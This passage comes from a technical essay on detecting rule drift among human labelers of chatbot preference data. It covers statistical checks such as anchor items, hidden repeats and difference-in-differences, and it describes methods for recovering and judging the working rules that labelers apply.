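| Same guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines, average for Groups 3 to 6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers who shared guidelines usually agreed more with each other than with workers who used the other group's, but the evidence is weak. Only three workers qualified to use Group 1's guidelines, and on information content they agreed less with each other than with the workers who used Group 2's. The researchers' own rules are better evidence that groups can diverge while each becomes more consistent. Some of the divergence may have come from how each pair initially read the short definitions.

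Agreement between annotators can also stay similar when the same people change many of their labels. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) divided 720 pairs of chatbot answers among 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators judged each pair in two formats, by rating both answers from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one. Kappa between annotators was similar, at 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the choices. Yet a person's preference was the same in both formats only 60% of the time, with "no preference" counted as a third option. Some of the other 40% would probably have changed even if the annotators had repeated the task in the same format, but the researchers did not test this.

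### Anchor items

The most direct way to detect a change is to give labelers the same items again. An anchor item is a pair of answers sent to labelers at intervals, with identical wording each time, mixed in with their ordinary work. If their choices on it change by more than chance would explain, something about the labelers or their situation has changed.

Stiennon and colleagues used a similar check to look for labeler drift. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from their baseline model and summaries written by people, and they tracked how often labelers preferred one to the other. That rate stayed constant to within noise.

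Organizations that run exams have long worried about the same problem in essay scoring, which they call rater drift. A scorer can become stricter or more lenient over weeks of marking. One common safeguard is to slip in essays that already have an agreed score. Another, useful for comparing results between years, is to have current scorers re-mark a sample of old essays. The second method suits preference labels better because it doesn't require a right answer.

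The hidden test items that projects use for quality control are often poor at detecting changes in the rules labelers apply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how the project's vendor, Scale AI, built such items from cases on which several trusted labelers agreed. These items expose careless work, but labelers mostly ask for clarifications about cases on which people disagree, so they could adopt many new rules without failing these tests.

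Good anchors are cases that the guidelines leave open. In the doctor example, a question about a paper cut would be much better than one about chest pain, because most labelers would pick the answer with the doctor line for chest pain both before and after the message. Leaving anchors out of labelers' quality scores also helps, because then nobody has a reason to work out the expected answer.

### Hidden repeats

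A hidden repeat is an item shown again, without notice, to a labeler who has already judged it. Hidden repeats help distinguish a change in one labeler's judgments from a change in who is labeling. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used them in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two of them read 1,000 passages containing the phrase and marked the uses that annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the repeated items the same label 76% of the time, and the other did so 84% of the time.

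Zamaraeva and colleagues told annotators to go with their own reaction, so there was hardly any rule for a clarification to change. Even so, one annotator seems to have become more sensitive. This person's few complaints about papers from 2019 all came in the second batch. They were annoyed by 11.5% of the uses in 2026 papers in the main set and 17.9% in a set they labeled later. The researchers had shuffled the items, so this kind of drift would affect old and new papers alike and distort the absolute rates more than the comparison between the years.

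Since people often change their minds for no particular reason, the direction of the switches matters more than their number. Suppose a labeler in the doctor example judged 40 doctor-line pairs before the message, picked the doctor line in 20, and judges the same pairs again afterward. If the labeler is 80% consistent and nothing has changed, about four answers should switch toward the doctor line and four away from it. Under the new rule, about 19 would switch toward it and one away. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, compares these two counts and excludes the items that stayed the same.

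### Items shared across teams

An investigator who starts after a suspected change may have no anchors from before it. They can still send the same items to every team in the same week, which at least shows whether the teams differ now. In the doctor example, one team would pick the doctor line 95% of the time and the others 50%.

Comparing teams' choices on shared items doesn't reveal which team changed, or whether the teams ever agreed. It also misses a new rule if every team has adopted it. If possible, some of the shared items should come from old batches, so that the investigator can also compare today's choices with the original ones.

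### Before and after a known clarification

If the channel map includes dated messages, an investigator can test each one using existing labels, even if no one planned for the test. For the doctor message, the investigator would find every pair in which exactly one answer mentions seeing a doctor, split the pairs at day 15, and compare how often that answer won before and after the split. This requires timestamps and a way to identify the pairs that the message covers.

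Daily results are more informative than two averages from before and after the message. A jump on day 15 suggests that the message caused the change. A rise that began on day 10 suggests that labelers were already following the rule, perhaps because one of them had proposed it, and that the team lead only wrote it down. A slow rise after the message might mean that labelers learned of the rule from corrections and never saw the message.

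The investigator can check the result by repeating the comparison where it should find no change, such as before and after a date when nobody posted anything, or on pairs to which the message doesn't apply. If the win rate jumps there too, the message is probably not the explanation.

It helps to run these checks before training on a batch. Ziegler and colleagues collected summarization labels while the model was training, retraining the reward model 19 times. They found it hard to keep data quality high for long, and often noticed a decline only after a training run had finished. For later work, they planned to collect labels in batches, which leaves time to inspect them.

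### How many judgments a test needs

A narrow rule is easy to detect with the right anchors and very hard to detect with the wrong ones. Suppose an investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For independent judgments and a two-sided test, the number needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

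Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates before and after the change, and $\bar p$ is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The denominator is the square of the change, so detecting a change one-third as large takes roughly nine times as many judgments or more.

The table applies the formula to the doctor example. It assumes that 20% of mixed anchors are doctor-line pairs, as in the ordinary work, and that the rate on the rest stays at 50%.

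| Anchors | Labelers | Rate before | Rate after | Judgments needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-line pairs only | Affected team | 50% | 95% | about 15 |
| Doctor-line pairs only | All three teams pooled | 50% | 65% | about 170 |
| Mixed | Affected team | 50% | 59% | about 480 |
| Mixed | All three teams pooled | 50% | 53% | about 4,360 |

The formula is rough for small samples. With 15 judgments per period, Fisher's exact test would detect the change in the first row about 74% of the time, and with 20, about 89%. The figures also assume that the judgments are independent, which they aren't if a few labelers supply most of them. If each labeler judges five anchors, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of judgments rises by 80%. Having the same labelers judge anchors in both periods offsets some of that increase.

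One overall preference rate can therefore miss a narrow rule. In the summarization project, the largest set of comparisons between human summaries and one version of the baseline had 12,779 labels. Comparing the early half of those labels with the late half would usually reveal an overall shift of 2.5 percentage points. But a rule that affected 2% of the comparisons and moved the preference rate among them by 45 points would change the overall rate by less than one point, and would probably go unnoticed. The steady rate gave Stiennon and colleagues good grounds to rule out a broad change in taste, but not a new rule about, say, summaries that mention someone's age.

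An investigator usually doesn't know in advance which rule to look for, so a reasonable compromise is to keep 20 or more anchors for each kind of case that labelers often ask about, and to report each kind and each team separately. Twenty such tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. Repeating a surprising result on fresh anchors helps rule out a false alarm before anyone confronts a team lead.

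### Using the other teams as a comparison

A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a new rule from anything else that happened in the same weeks. If other teams did similar work without hearing of the rule, their labels show what would probably have happened anyway. The investigator subtracts their change from the affected team's change, a method known as difference-in-differences:

$$(95\% - 50\%) - (50\% - 50\%) = 45 \text{ percentage points}$$

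The second bracket is zero here because the other two teams stayed at 50%. If they had risen to 58%, perhaps because a news story about a missed heart attack made everyone more cautious, the estimate would be 45 minus 8, or 37 points. That may be too low, because a team at 95% has little room to rise further. Log odds avoid this ceiling. On that scale, the affected team rose by 2.9 and the others would have risen by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the message would be 2.6.

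With 50 doctor-line judgments from each team in each period, the 95% confidence interval around the original 45 points would be about 25 to 65. That is precise enough to establish that the team changed, but it gives little information about how strictly labelers apply the rule.

The method depends on the teams' rates having moved in parallel before the message, which the investigator can check if data from earlier weeks is available. It also depends on the rule staying in one team. If a labeler passes the message to a friend in another team, that team's rate rises too and the estimate shrinks. If a clarification reached everyone at once, there is no team to compare against, so the investigator has to use anchors that the clarification doesn't cover.

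### Rival causes and how to check them

Even a clear change in agreement between labelers may have nothing to do with a rule. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) examined a project in which three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Randolph's kappa, a version of kappa that assumes people who guess would pick every label equally often, was 0.76 for the whole project, which is "excellent" by the usual convention. However, it fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, and more than half of that drop came between batches four and five.

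The researchers tested possible explanations one at a time. Tweet length and labeling speed made almost no difference. Two students gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may be a sign of inattention. The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last label on a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The gaps were longest in the late batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines.

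Abdulmumin and colleagues report that the students worked independently, but near-perfect agreement within a single minute could mean that they were sitting together and talking. If so, the early figures were too high, and the decline is partly due to the three students starting to work alone. The timestamps alone can't confirm this or rule it out, but asking the students might.

A change in the mix of questions can shift how often labelers choose the doctor line, even if they still apply the same rules. Suppose they choose it in 90% of pairs about urgent symptoms and 40% of pairs about minor ones. If the share of urgent questions rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 50% to 70%. Anchors avoid this problem because their content is fixed. With ordinary labels, the investigator has to compare urgent pairs with urgent pairs and minor pairs with minor pairs.

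Turnover can also change the labels, because new labelers may bring different habits and the people who leave may have been the strictest. Restricting the comparison to labelers who worked in both periods removes this effect, but it can also hide a change the investigator wants to find. If a trainer now teaches the doctor rule to every new hire, the applied specification has changed even though no individual labeler has. Results for old and new labelers on the same anchors should therefore be reported side by side.

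**Fatigue.** Tiredness can bias judgments in one direction as well as make them noisier. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. From the figures alone, this drop could look like the effect of a mid-morning instruction to be more cautious.

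Attention checks may not catch the problem. In a well-known set of image labels, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions. The researchers selected these nine because their accuracy had fallen, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are. The simplest way to tell fatigue from a rule change is to plot a labeler's anchor results against the time since their last break. Fatigue should ease overnight, whereas the labeler will still be following a rule from a chat message the next morning.

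**Strain shared by a whole team.** Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a slower effect that a night's rest might not remove. They suggest that labelers' preferences may shift under sustained stress, for instance if they also review disturbing material. If $p_s$ is the probability that a labeler in state $s$ prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, the reward model learns from the average over the states that labelers are in:

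$$\bar p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

If labelers' states vary at random around a stable view, collecting more labels averages out the variation. If most of a team is under the same strain, the average shifts, and neither more labels nor agreement checks help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they report no measurements, so the effect may be small. Unlike the doctor rule's effect, a shift caused by strain should appear in many kinds of pairs, and also among labelers who share the same conditions but never saw the message.

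**Changing model outputs.** Labelers judge answers from a model that changes during training. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to score answers from 1 to 10, but the scores tended to drift as labelers adjusted to the new samples. An answer that earned an 8 in the first week might earn a 6 once better answers surrounded it. Because of this and other problems with scores, they switched to having labelers pick the best of four answers.

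Having labelers choose between answers avoids the problem of a shifting scale, but a new model can still change the win rate. If the model tends to put the doctor line in its better answers, labelers will pick the doctor line more often even if the rules they apply haven't changed. Anchors made from old outputs distinguish this effect from a rule change. If the win rate rises on new pairs but stays flat on the anchors, the model is the more likely cause. A redesigned labeling form can also change choices, as Dsouza and Kovatchev's results suggest, so the dates of form changes belong on the same timeline as the clarifications.

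Labelers who remember an anchor may repeat their earlier choice, which hides a real change. Those who recognize it as a test may follow the written guidelines on that item and the team lead's rule on everything else. Labelers could have recognized the hidden test items in the project by Ziegler and colleagues. Those items came from the model before training, so they looked like any other item at first but became distinguishable as the model changed.

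The investigator can measure the effect of labelers remembering their earlier answers by holding back a random half of the anchors until the second period. If labelers choose the doctor line in 95% of the anchors they are seeing for the first time but only 70% of those they have seen before, memory is hiding part of the change. When anchors begin to stand out, the investigator should replace them with items made from recent outputs. The old and new anchors should overlap for a few weeks so that a difference between the two sets isn't mistaken for a change in the labelers.

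## Recovering the applied rules from the labels

When a team goes from choosing the answer with a line about seeing a doctor 50% of the time to choosing it 95% of the time, an investigator knows that the team's rules have changed but not what the new rule is. The team may now prefer any answer that mentions a doctor, the more cautious answer, or the longer answer, since the line adds words. Each of these rules would raise the rate, but a reward model would learn something different from each.

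Some methods for identifying the rule labelers applied use labels the project already has, so they are cheap and allow comparisons with the period before the change. Others collect new judgments or ask labelers for their reasons. These cost more but are better at distinguishing between rules that usually lead to the same choice.

### Regression on named features

If the investigator can guess which features matter, logistic regression can estimate how much weight labelers give to each. The investigator records how the two answers in each pair differ on every feature, and adds terms for team and date:

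$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_1 D + \beta_2 DT + \beta_3 DW + \beta_4 DTW + \gamma L$$

Here $D$ is 1 if only answer A has the doctor line, −1 if only answer B has it, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 for the team that got the chat message, $W$ is 1 from day 15 onward, and $L$ is the difference in length between the answers. $\beta_1$ is the weight the other teams gave the doctor line before day 15, and $\beta_2$ is how much the affected team's weight differed from theirs in that period. $\beta_3$ is the change in the other teams' weight from day 15 onward, and $\beta_4$ is the affected team's additional change.

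If length has no effect, $\beta_4$ in the example is 2.9, the increase in the affected team's log odds, and the other three weights are zero. With 50 doctor-line pairs per team in each period, the 95% confidence interval for $\beta_4$ would be about 1.5 to 4.4.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used regression to compare the same people's rules at different times. Over three to five sessions, 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and drinking habits before diagnosis. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some of the differences between models must be estimation error, because 60 choices are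 not many for estimating eight weights, but that error alone would not grow with the time between sessions.

For most scenarios, Keswani and colleagues drew each patient's features independently at random, so one feature could rarely stand in for another. Even so, when some participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important, their choices did not show why. They might have been tired, or they might have thought the question through and settled on a simpler rule.

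A regression can also test whether one feature's effect differs between batches. In the "rather than" study, Zamaraeva and colleagues found no sign that one of their main effects had changed between batches for either annotator (p = 0.82 and 0.54). However, one annotator's annoyance at passages with "we" as the subject appeared only in the second batch, which they labeled after analyzing the first. This annotator may have picked up a new rule from the analysis, or the pattern may be due to chance.

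Features of chatbot answers tend to occur together, so a rule that labelers appear to follow may reflect a different feature, especially length. In the preference data used for *JudgeSense* (2026), annotators chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of usable comparisons. In *PRISM-X* (2026), flattery and excessive agreement predicted people's preferences less strongly once the researchers added length to the regression, though the effect did not disappear. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimated that about 66% of annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length. That figure doesn't separate a bias toward long answers from a preference for what the extra words contain.

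Including length in the regression helps only if the doctor line sometimes appears in the shorter answer. Otherwise, the data can't distinguish the two rules, whatever the software reports. Selecting pairs to balance length can make one group harder to judge than the other. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* had equal numbers of pairs won by longer and shorter answers, but annotators had been unanimous on 54% of the pairs in one group and 16% in the other. A judge who was good at close calls would therefore have looked biased about length.

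### Asking a language model to propose the rules

A regression can't find a rule about a feature nobody listed. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, have a language model suggest the rules instead. The method runs Anthropic's Constitutional AI in reverse, starting from the judgments and looking for written principles that would reproduce them:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
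2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labeled pairs. For each pair, it reports which answer the principle favors or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. The software discards principles that don't help to predict the labels or that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones.

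As a first test, the researchers made 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The method often recovered principles close to the originals. They then reversed every label in a set of human preference data. Without principles, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, its choices matched 66% of the labels on 65 other pairs.

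On the original labels, the principles did not help GPT-4o match the human choices, because it already matched most of them without help. An investigator should always run the same model without the principles for comparison. A model that favors doctor lines by default could predict the affected team's labels well even if the recovered rule were wrong.

Findeis and colleagues also compared two groups of people from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about controversial topics. People born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and people born in another had ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The method produced principles that favored concise answers for the first group and often favored more detail for the second. Each set of principles predicted its own group's choices better than the other's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used only pairs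 in which the first group had chosen Mistral or the second had rejected Llama, and they tested the principles on the same pairs. If Mistral tends to write short answers, choosing it will look like a preference for brevity.

Pooling labels from different datasets can hide the fact that their labelers followed opposite rules. One of the 400 candidate principles the researchers tested favored neutrality over providing information. It matched 58% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots.

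An investigator could look for a clarification by extracting principles from the affected team's labels after day 15 and testing them on every team and period. The doctor rule would produce a net gain of 18 correct predictions per 100 labels from that team, compared with 6 per 100 across all three teams. The 10% cutoff needs care because it would discard a rule that applied to only 3% of pairs, as a rule about pregnancy might.

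*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that measures how closely labels follow each trait in a list. A language model marks which of two answers shows more of the trait, and the toolkit calculates kappa, the agreement between those marks and the human choices, corrected for chance. It multiplies kappa by relevance, the share of pairs in which the answers differ in that trait, to get a score called strength. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the strongest preferences were for structured formatting (0.17) and longer answers (0.16).

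The toolkit can also compare groups who labeled the same conversations. In the MultiPref dataset, the preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Each human group had two sets of labels, and the strengths measured from the two sets differed by at most 0.02, so the gap between experts and non-experts is unlikely to be noise.

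Strength is less suited to narrow rules. After day 15, the doctor rule is relevant to 20% of pairs in the affected team and has a kappa of 0.90, with chance agreement set at 50% as in the toolkit. Its strength is therefore 0.18. A mild preference that applied to every pair and predicted 59% of them would get the same score. Reporting kappa and relevance separately distinguishes the two cases.

### Finding features nobody named

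Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for differences between answers before consulting the labels. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active in any pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match its actual values. A regression then estimates how each remaining feature affects an answer's win rate, with length held constant.

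The researchers applied this to seven datasets. The table shows some of the preferences they found.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
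| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |

The sustainability result illustrates the risk of treating a feature that predicts labels as a rule the annotators followed. Three-quarters of the annotators on Community Alignment placed themselves in the political center or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, so the annotators may have been penalizing answers that went off topic. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

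The dislike of refusals on LMArena was better supported. The researchers confirmed that many of these pairs contained one response that correctly refused a toxic request and one that complied. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

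Movva and colleagues found that the features predicted preferences less well than a reward model trained on the full text. The features' average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the features describe answers and ignore the prompt. If a team preferred the line about seeing a doctor for chest pain but not for paper cuts, the method would produce one average preference.

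Across five datasets, 43 of the 50 leading features from this method significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method also missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena, but its principles tended to be broader, so an investigator might use both methods.

Movva and colleagues also allowed a feature's weight to vary between annotators. On average, annotators disliked paragraphs where a list was possible, but an estimated 18% preferred them. In a related test, the researchers found features whose weights differed by annotators' country, education or politics. An investigator could run the same test with team and week in place of country.

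### False finds and missing cases

An investigator who doesn't know which rule the labelers applied has to test many candidates, which produces more false positives. Testing 32 features across three teams and ten weeks takes 960 comparisons, and about 48 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Movva and colleagues used, reduces false positives by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but it can also cause the investigator to miss weak rules.

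Another safeguard is to find rules that fit one half of the data and test them on the other half. Splitting by labeler is safer than splitting by pair, because otherwise one prolific labeler's habits would appear in both halves, and a rule based on them would seem to be confirmed. If the aim is to find a team's rule, each half should contain several labelers from that team.

Labels can't reveal how people would judge cases they never saw. If both answers in every pair mention a doctor, or neither does, the labels can't show whether annotators followed the doctor rule. Movva and colleagues therefore distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those the labels express. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment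 had one model write four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differed more in substance. Someone who looked only at PRISM might have concluded that annotators had no view on sustainability.

### Minimal pairs

An investigator who suspects that labelers follow a particular rule can test it with minimal pairs, each made of two answers that differ in only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting can also change other things, such as grammar. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

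The results suggest that labelers preferred structure, such as lists, but may not have preferred jargon itself. In a sample of existing training data, labelers chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. On the minimal pairs, people still tended to favor structure. But reward models trained on the existing data differed from the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs, and they scored the answer with jargon higher more often than people chose it. The small advantage for jargon in the original labels may have come from something that accompanied it, such as greater detail. This evidence is indirect because the prompts, and probably the people, differed between the training data and the minimal pairs.

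Minimal pairs can also show which cases a rule covers. The table gives the choices a labeler would make in the doctor example under each of four possible rules. In each case, the two answers differ only by one added sentence.

| Question and added sentence | Prefer mentions of a doctor | Prefer longer answers | Prefer caution | Prefer a doctor only if there is danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain: "See a doctor." | Added | Added | Added | Added |
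| Paper cut: "See a doctor." | Added | Added | Added | No preference |
| Paper cut: "Ask a pharmacist if unsure." | No preference | Added | Added | No preference |
| Paper cut: a sentence repeating earlier advice | No preference | Added | No preference | No preference |

The chest-pain pair can't tell any of these rules apart, although it looks like the natural place to start. The three paper-cut pairs together can tell all four apart. Every team should judge the same pairs, mixed into ordinary work, as with anchor items.

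When two answers are otherwise identical, labelers may use the doctor line only to break a tie. To measure how much the rule matters, the investigator also needs pairs in which the answer with the doctor line is worse in some other way. If the team chooses that answer even when it gives the wrong way to clean a cut, they are putting the rule ahead of the guidelines.

### Asking labelers how they decide

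A labeler may be able to state the rule in one sentence and say who taught it. Survey researchers use cognitive interviews to find out how people understand a question. The interviewer asks someone to think aloud while answering, then follows up on particular words and choices. With labelers, useful questions include "What would have to change for you to pick the other answer?" and "How did you learn to judge this kind of case?" The interviewer should ask these before mentioning the suspected rule, since a labeler asked about doctor lines may start to notice them.

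In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain why repeated judgments can't replace such questions. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent, so hidden repeats reveal no problem. The researchers recommend cognitive interviews or an analysis of differential item functioning, a method from test design that looks for items on which otherwise comparable members of different groups respond differently. In the doctor example, these items would be the doctor-line pairs.

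Some judgments may have no rule behind them. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as responses without any real preference. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the proportion can't be generalized to all labels. The findings do suggest checking that a labeler judges a kind of case consistently before asking for the rule, because someone who guessed may still offer a plausible reason.

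Even sincere explanations can be incomplete. Movva and colleagues compared their features with the reasons that annotators on Community Alignment wrote for their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features. The explanations therefore contain information about the choices, but a third of them would have seemed to fit features chosen at random.

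Projects can ask annotators for their reasons soon after each choice. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required 16 annotators to write down the main reason for each preference between two long reports. The guidelines also listed positive and negative signals for each quality, so annotators could have used that wording to explain choices they made for other reasons.

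Investigators can partly check a labeler's account of their rule by tracking what the labeler reads. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked mouse movements to see which parts of a prompt and two answers people read. In about half of the trials, annotators reread an answer, usually the one they went on to choose. They rarely returned to the prompt. If a labeler says they judge answers by the quality of the explanation but keeps skipping to the last line, the investigator has reason to doubt that account. The labeler might be looking for a line about seeing a doctor, or might just be in a hurry.

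As a stricter check, the interviewer uses the stated rule to predict what the labeler will choose on 20 new pairs, including some where the rule conflicts with the guidelines. The interviewer writes down these predictions, then sends the labeler the pairs as ordinary work.

### Comparisons across dates and groups

Researchers have tried these methods on different kinds of comparisons, and few come close to what an investigator of clarifications needs.

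| Method | Across dates | Across groups or people |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on named features | Yes: Keswani and colleagues compared sessions, and Zamaraeva and colleagues compared batches | Yes: Keswani and colleagues modeled each person separately |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | No | Yes: two regional groups and two individual users |
| *Feedback Forensics* | Only for changes in models, not in labelers | Yes: experts, non-experts and an AI model |
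| *What's in My Human Feedback?* | No | Yes: individuals and demographic groups |
| Minimal pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues used them | No | People against models, with human judgments pooled |
| Cognitive interviews | Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them but report no such comparison | Same |

None of these studies compared work teams before and after a dated clarification. The same statistics would easily apply to that comparison, with teams or weeks replacing regions or sessions. Evidence is missing on how often the methods would find a real rule posted in a chat room. A lab could measure this by giving one team a harmless extra rule and asking an analyst who doesn't know the rule to recover it from the labels.

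### Comparing the recovered rules with the guidelines

To compare the two sets of rules, the investigator breaks the guidelines into statements that each predict a choice, such as "reject an unsafe answer". The investigator then finds the pairs to which each statement applies and calculates how often each team followed it. A separate list holds the recovered rules that don't follow from any statement.

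Writing the statements as precise conditions also exposes gaps. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes eight safety rules that depend on ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes. There are 10 × 2⁹, or 5,120, possible combinations, and no rule applies to 476 of them. The count doesn't show how often such cases come up in practice, but an investigator can list them to see where labelers would have had to ask someone or guess.

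Suppose that in half of the doctor-line pairs, the doctor line is in the less helpful answer, and that both answers are safe. The two unaffected teams choose the more helpful answer 85% of the time. The affected team chooses it 98% of the time when it has the doctor line and 8% of the time when it doesn't, which averages 53%. The comparison might then look like this, with the other figures also invented:

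| Rule | In the guidelines? | Other teams follow it | Affected team follows it | Status in the affected team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject an unsafe answer | Yes | 96% | 96% | Written and applied |
| Prefer the more helpful answer, in safe doctor-line pairs | Yes | 85% | 53% | Written but not applied |
| Prefer the answer with the doctor line | No | 50% | 95% | Applied but not written |
| Reject advice to exceed the maximum dose | Yes | No such pairs | No such pairs | Untested |

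The second row has to name the kind of pair because the affected team may still prefer the more helpful answer everywhere else, so averaged over all pairs, it would seem to follow the rule fairly well. There is also no natural percentage at which a rule counts as applied. Labels that match the rule 85% of the time may be as good as anyone manages for helpfulness, which is hard to judge, but would be poor for a rule about word counts.

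People can also dispute whether a rule counts as written. If the team lead appeals to the safety exception, the minimal pairs about paper cuts can settle the dispute. In less obvious cases, the investigator can ask two people who haven't seen the labels whether the guidelines imply the recovered rule. If they disagree, the guidelines are ambiguous on that point.

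## Deciding which working rules to adopt, reject or leave to judgment

Once an investigator has recovered a working rule from the labels, someone at the lab has to decide whether to keep it. The doctor rule may be a team lead's poor guess, or it may be a rule the guideline writers would have added after reading more questions about chest pain. Good reasons for keeping or rejecting a rule depend on what the lab wants its labels to record.

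### Labels as policy and labels as opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the one belief set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, as in a detailed survey. A company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ about hate speech needs descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better, but they warn that if a project doesn't choose between them, its labels will neither follow one policy nor capture a usable range of opinion.

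They illustrated the difference with 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, who labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave their personal feeling, 0.78 in the group that got detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in the group that had to judge whether posts met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition. Asking annotators to apply a standard raised agreement only when the guidelines spelled it out. The high kappa means that annotators applied similar rules, but those rules could still have been bad.

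On the prescriptive view, labelers who depart from the policy have either made an error or exposed a fault in the guidelines, and someone has to act in both cases. One advantage is that outsiders can read and object to a written policy. On the descriptive view, tight rules erase the information the lab is paying for. The doctor message erased some of that information even if its advice was sound, because the affected team's later choices mostly reflect the team lead's opinion.

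A lab that wants opinions has a different problem, which is getting them from enough people to represent the public. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. Most preference pairs get one to three, so the labels reflect the taste of a few contractors rather than the public's.

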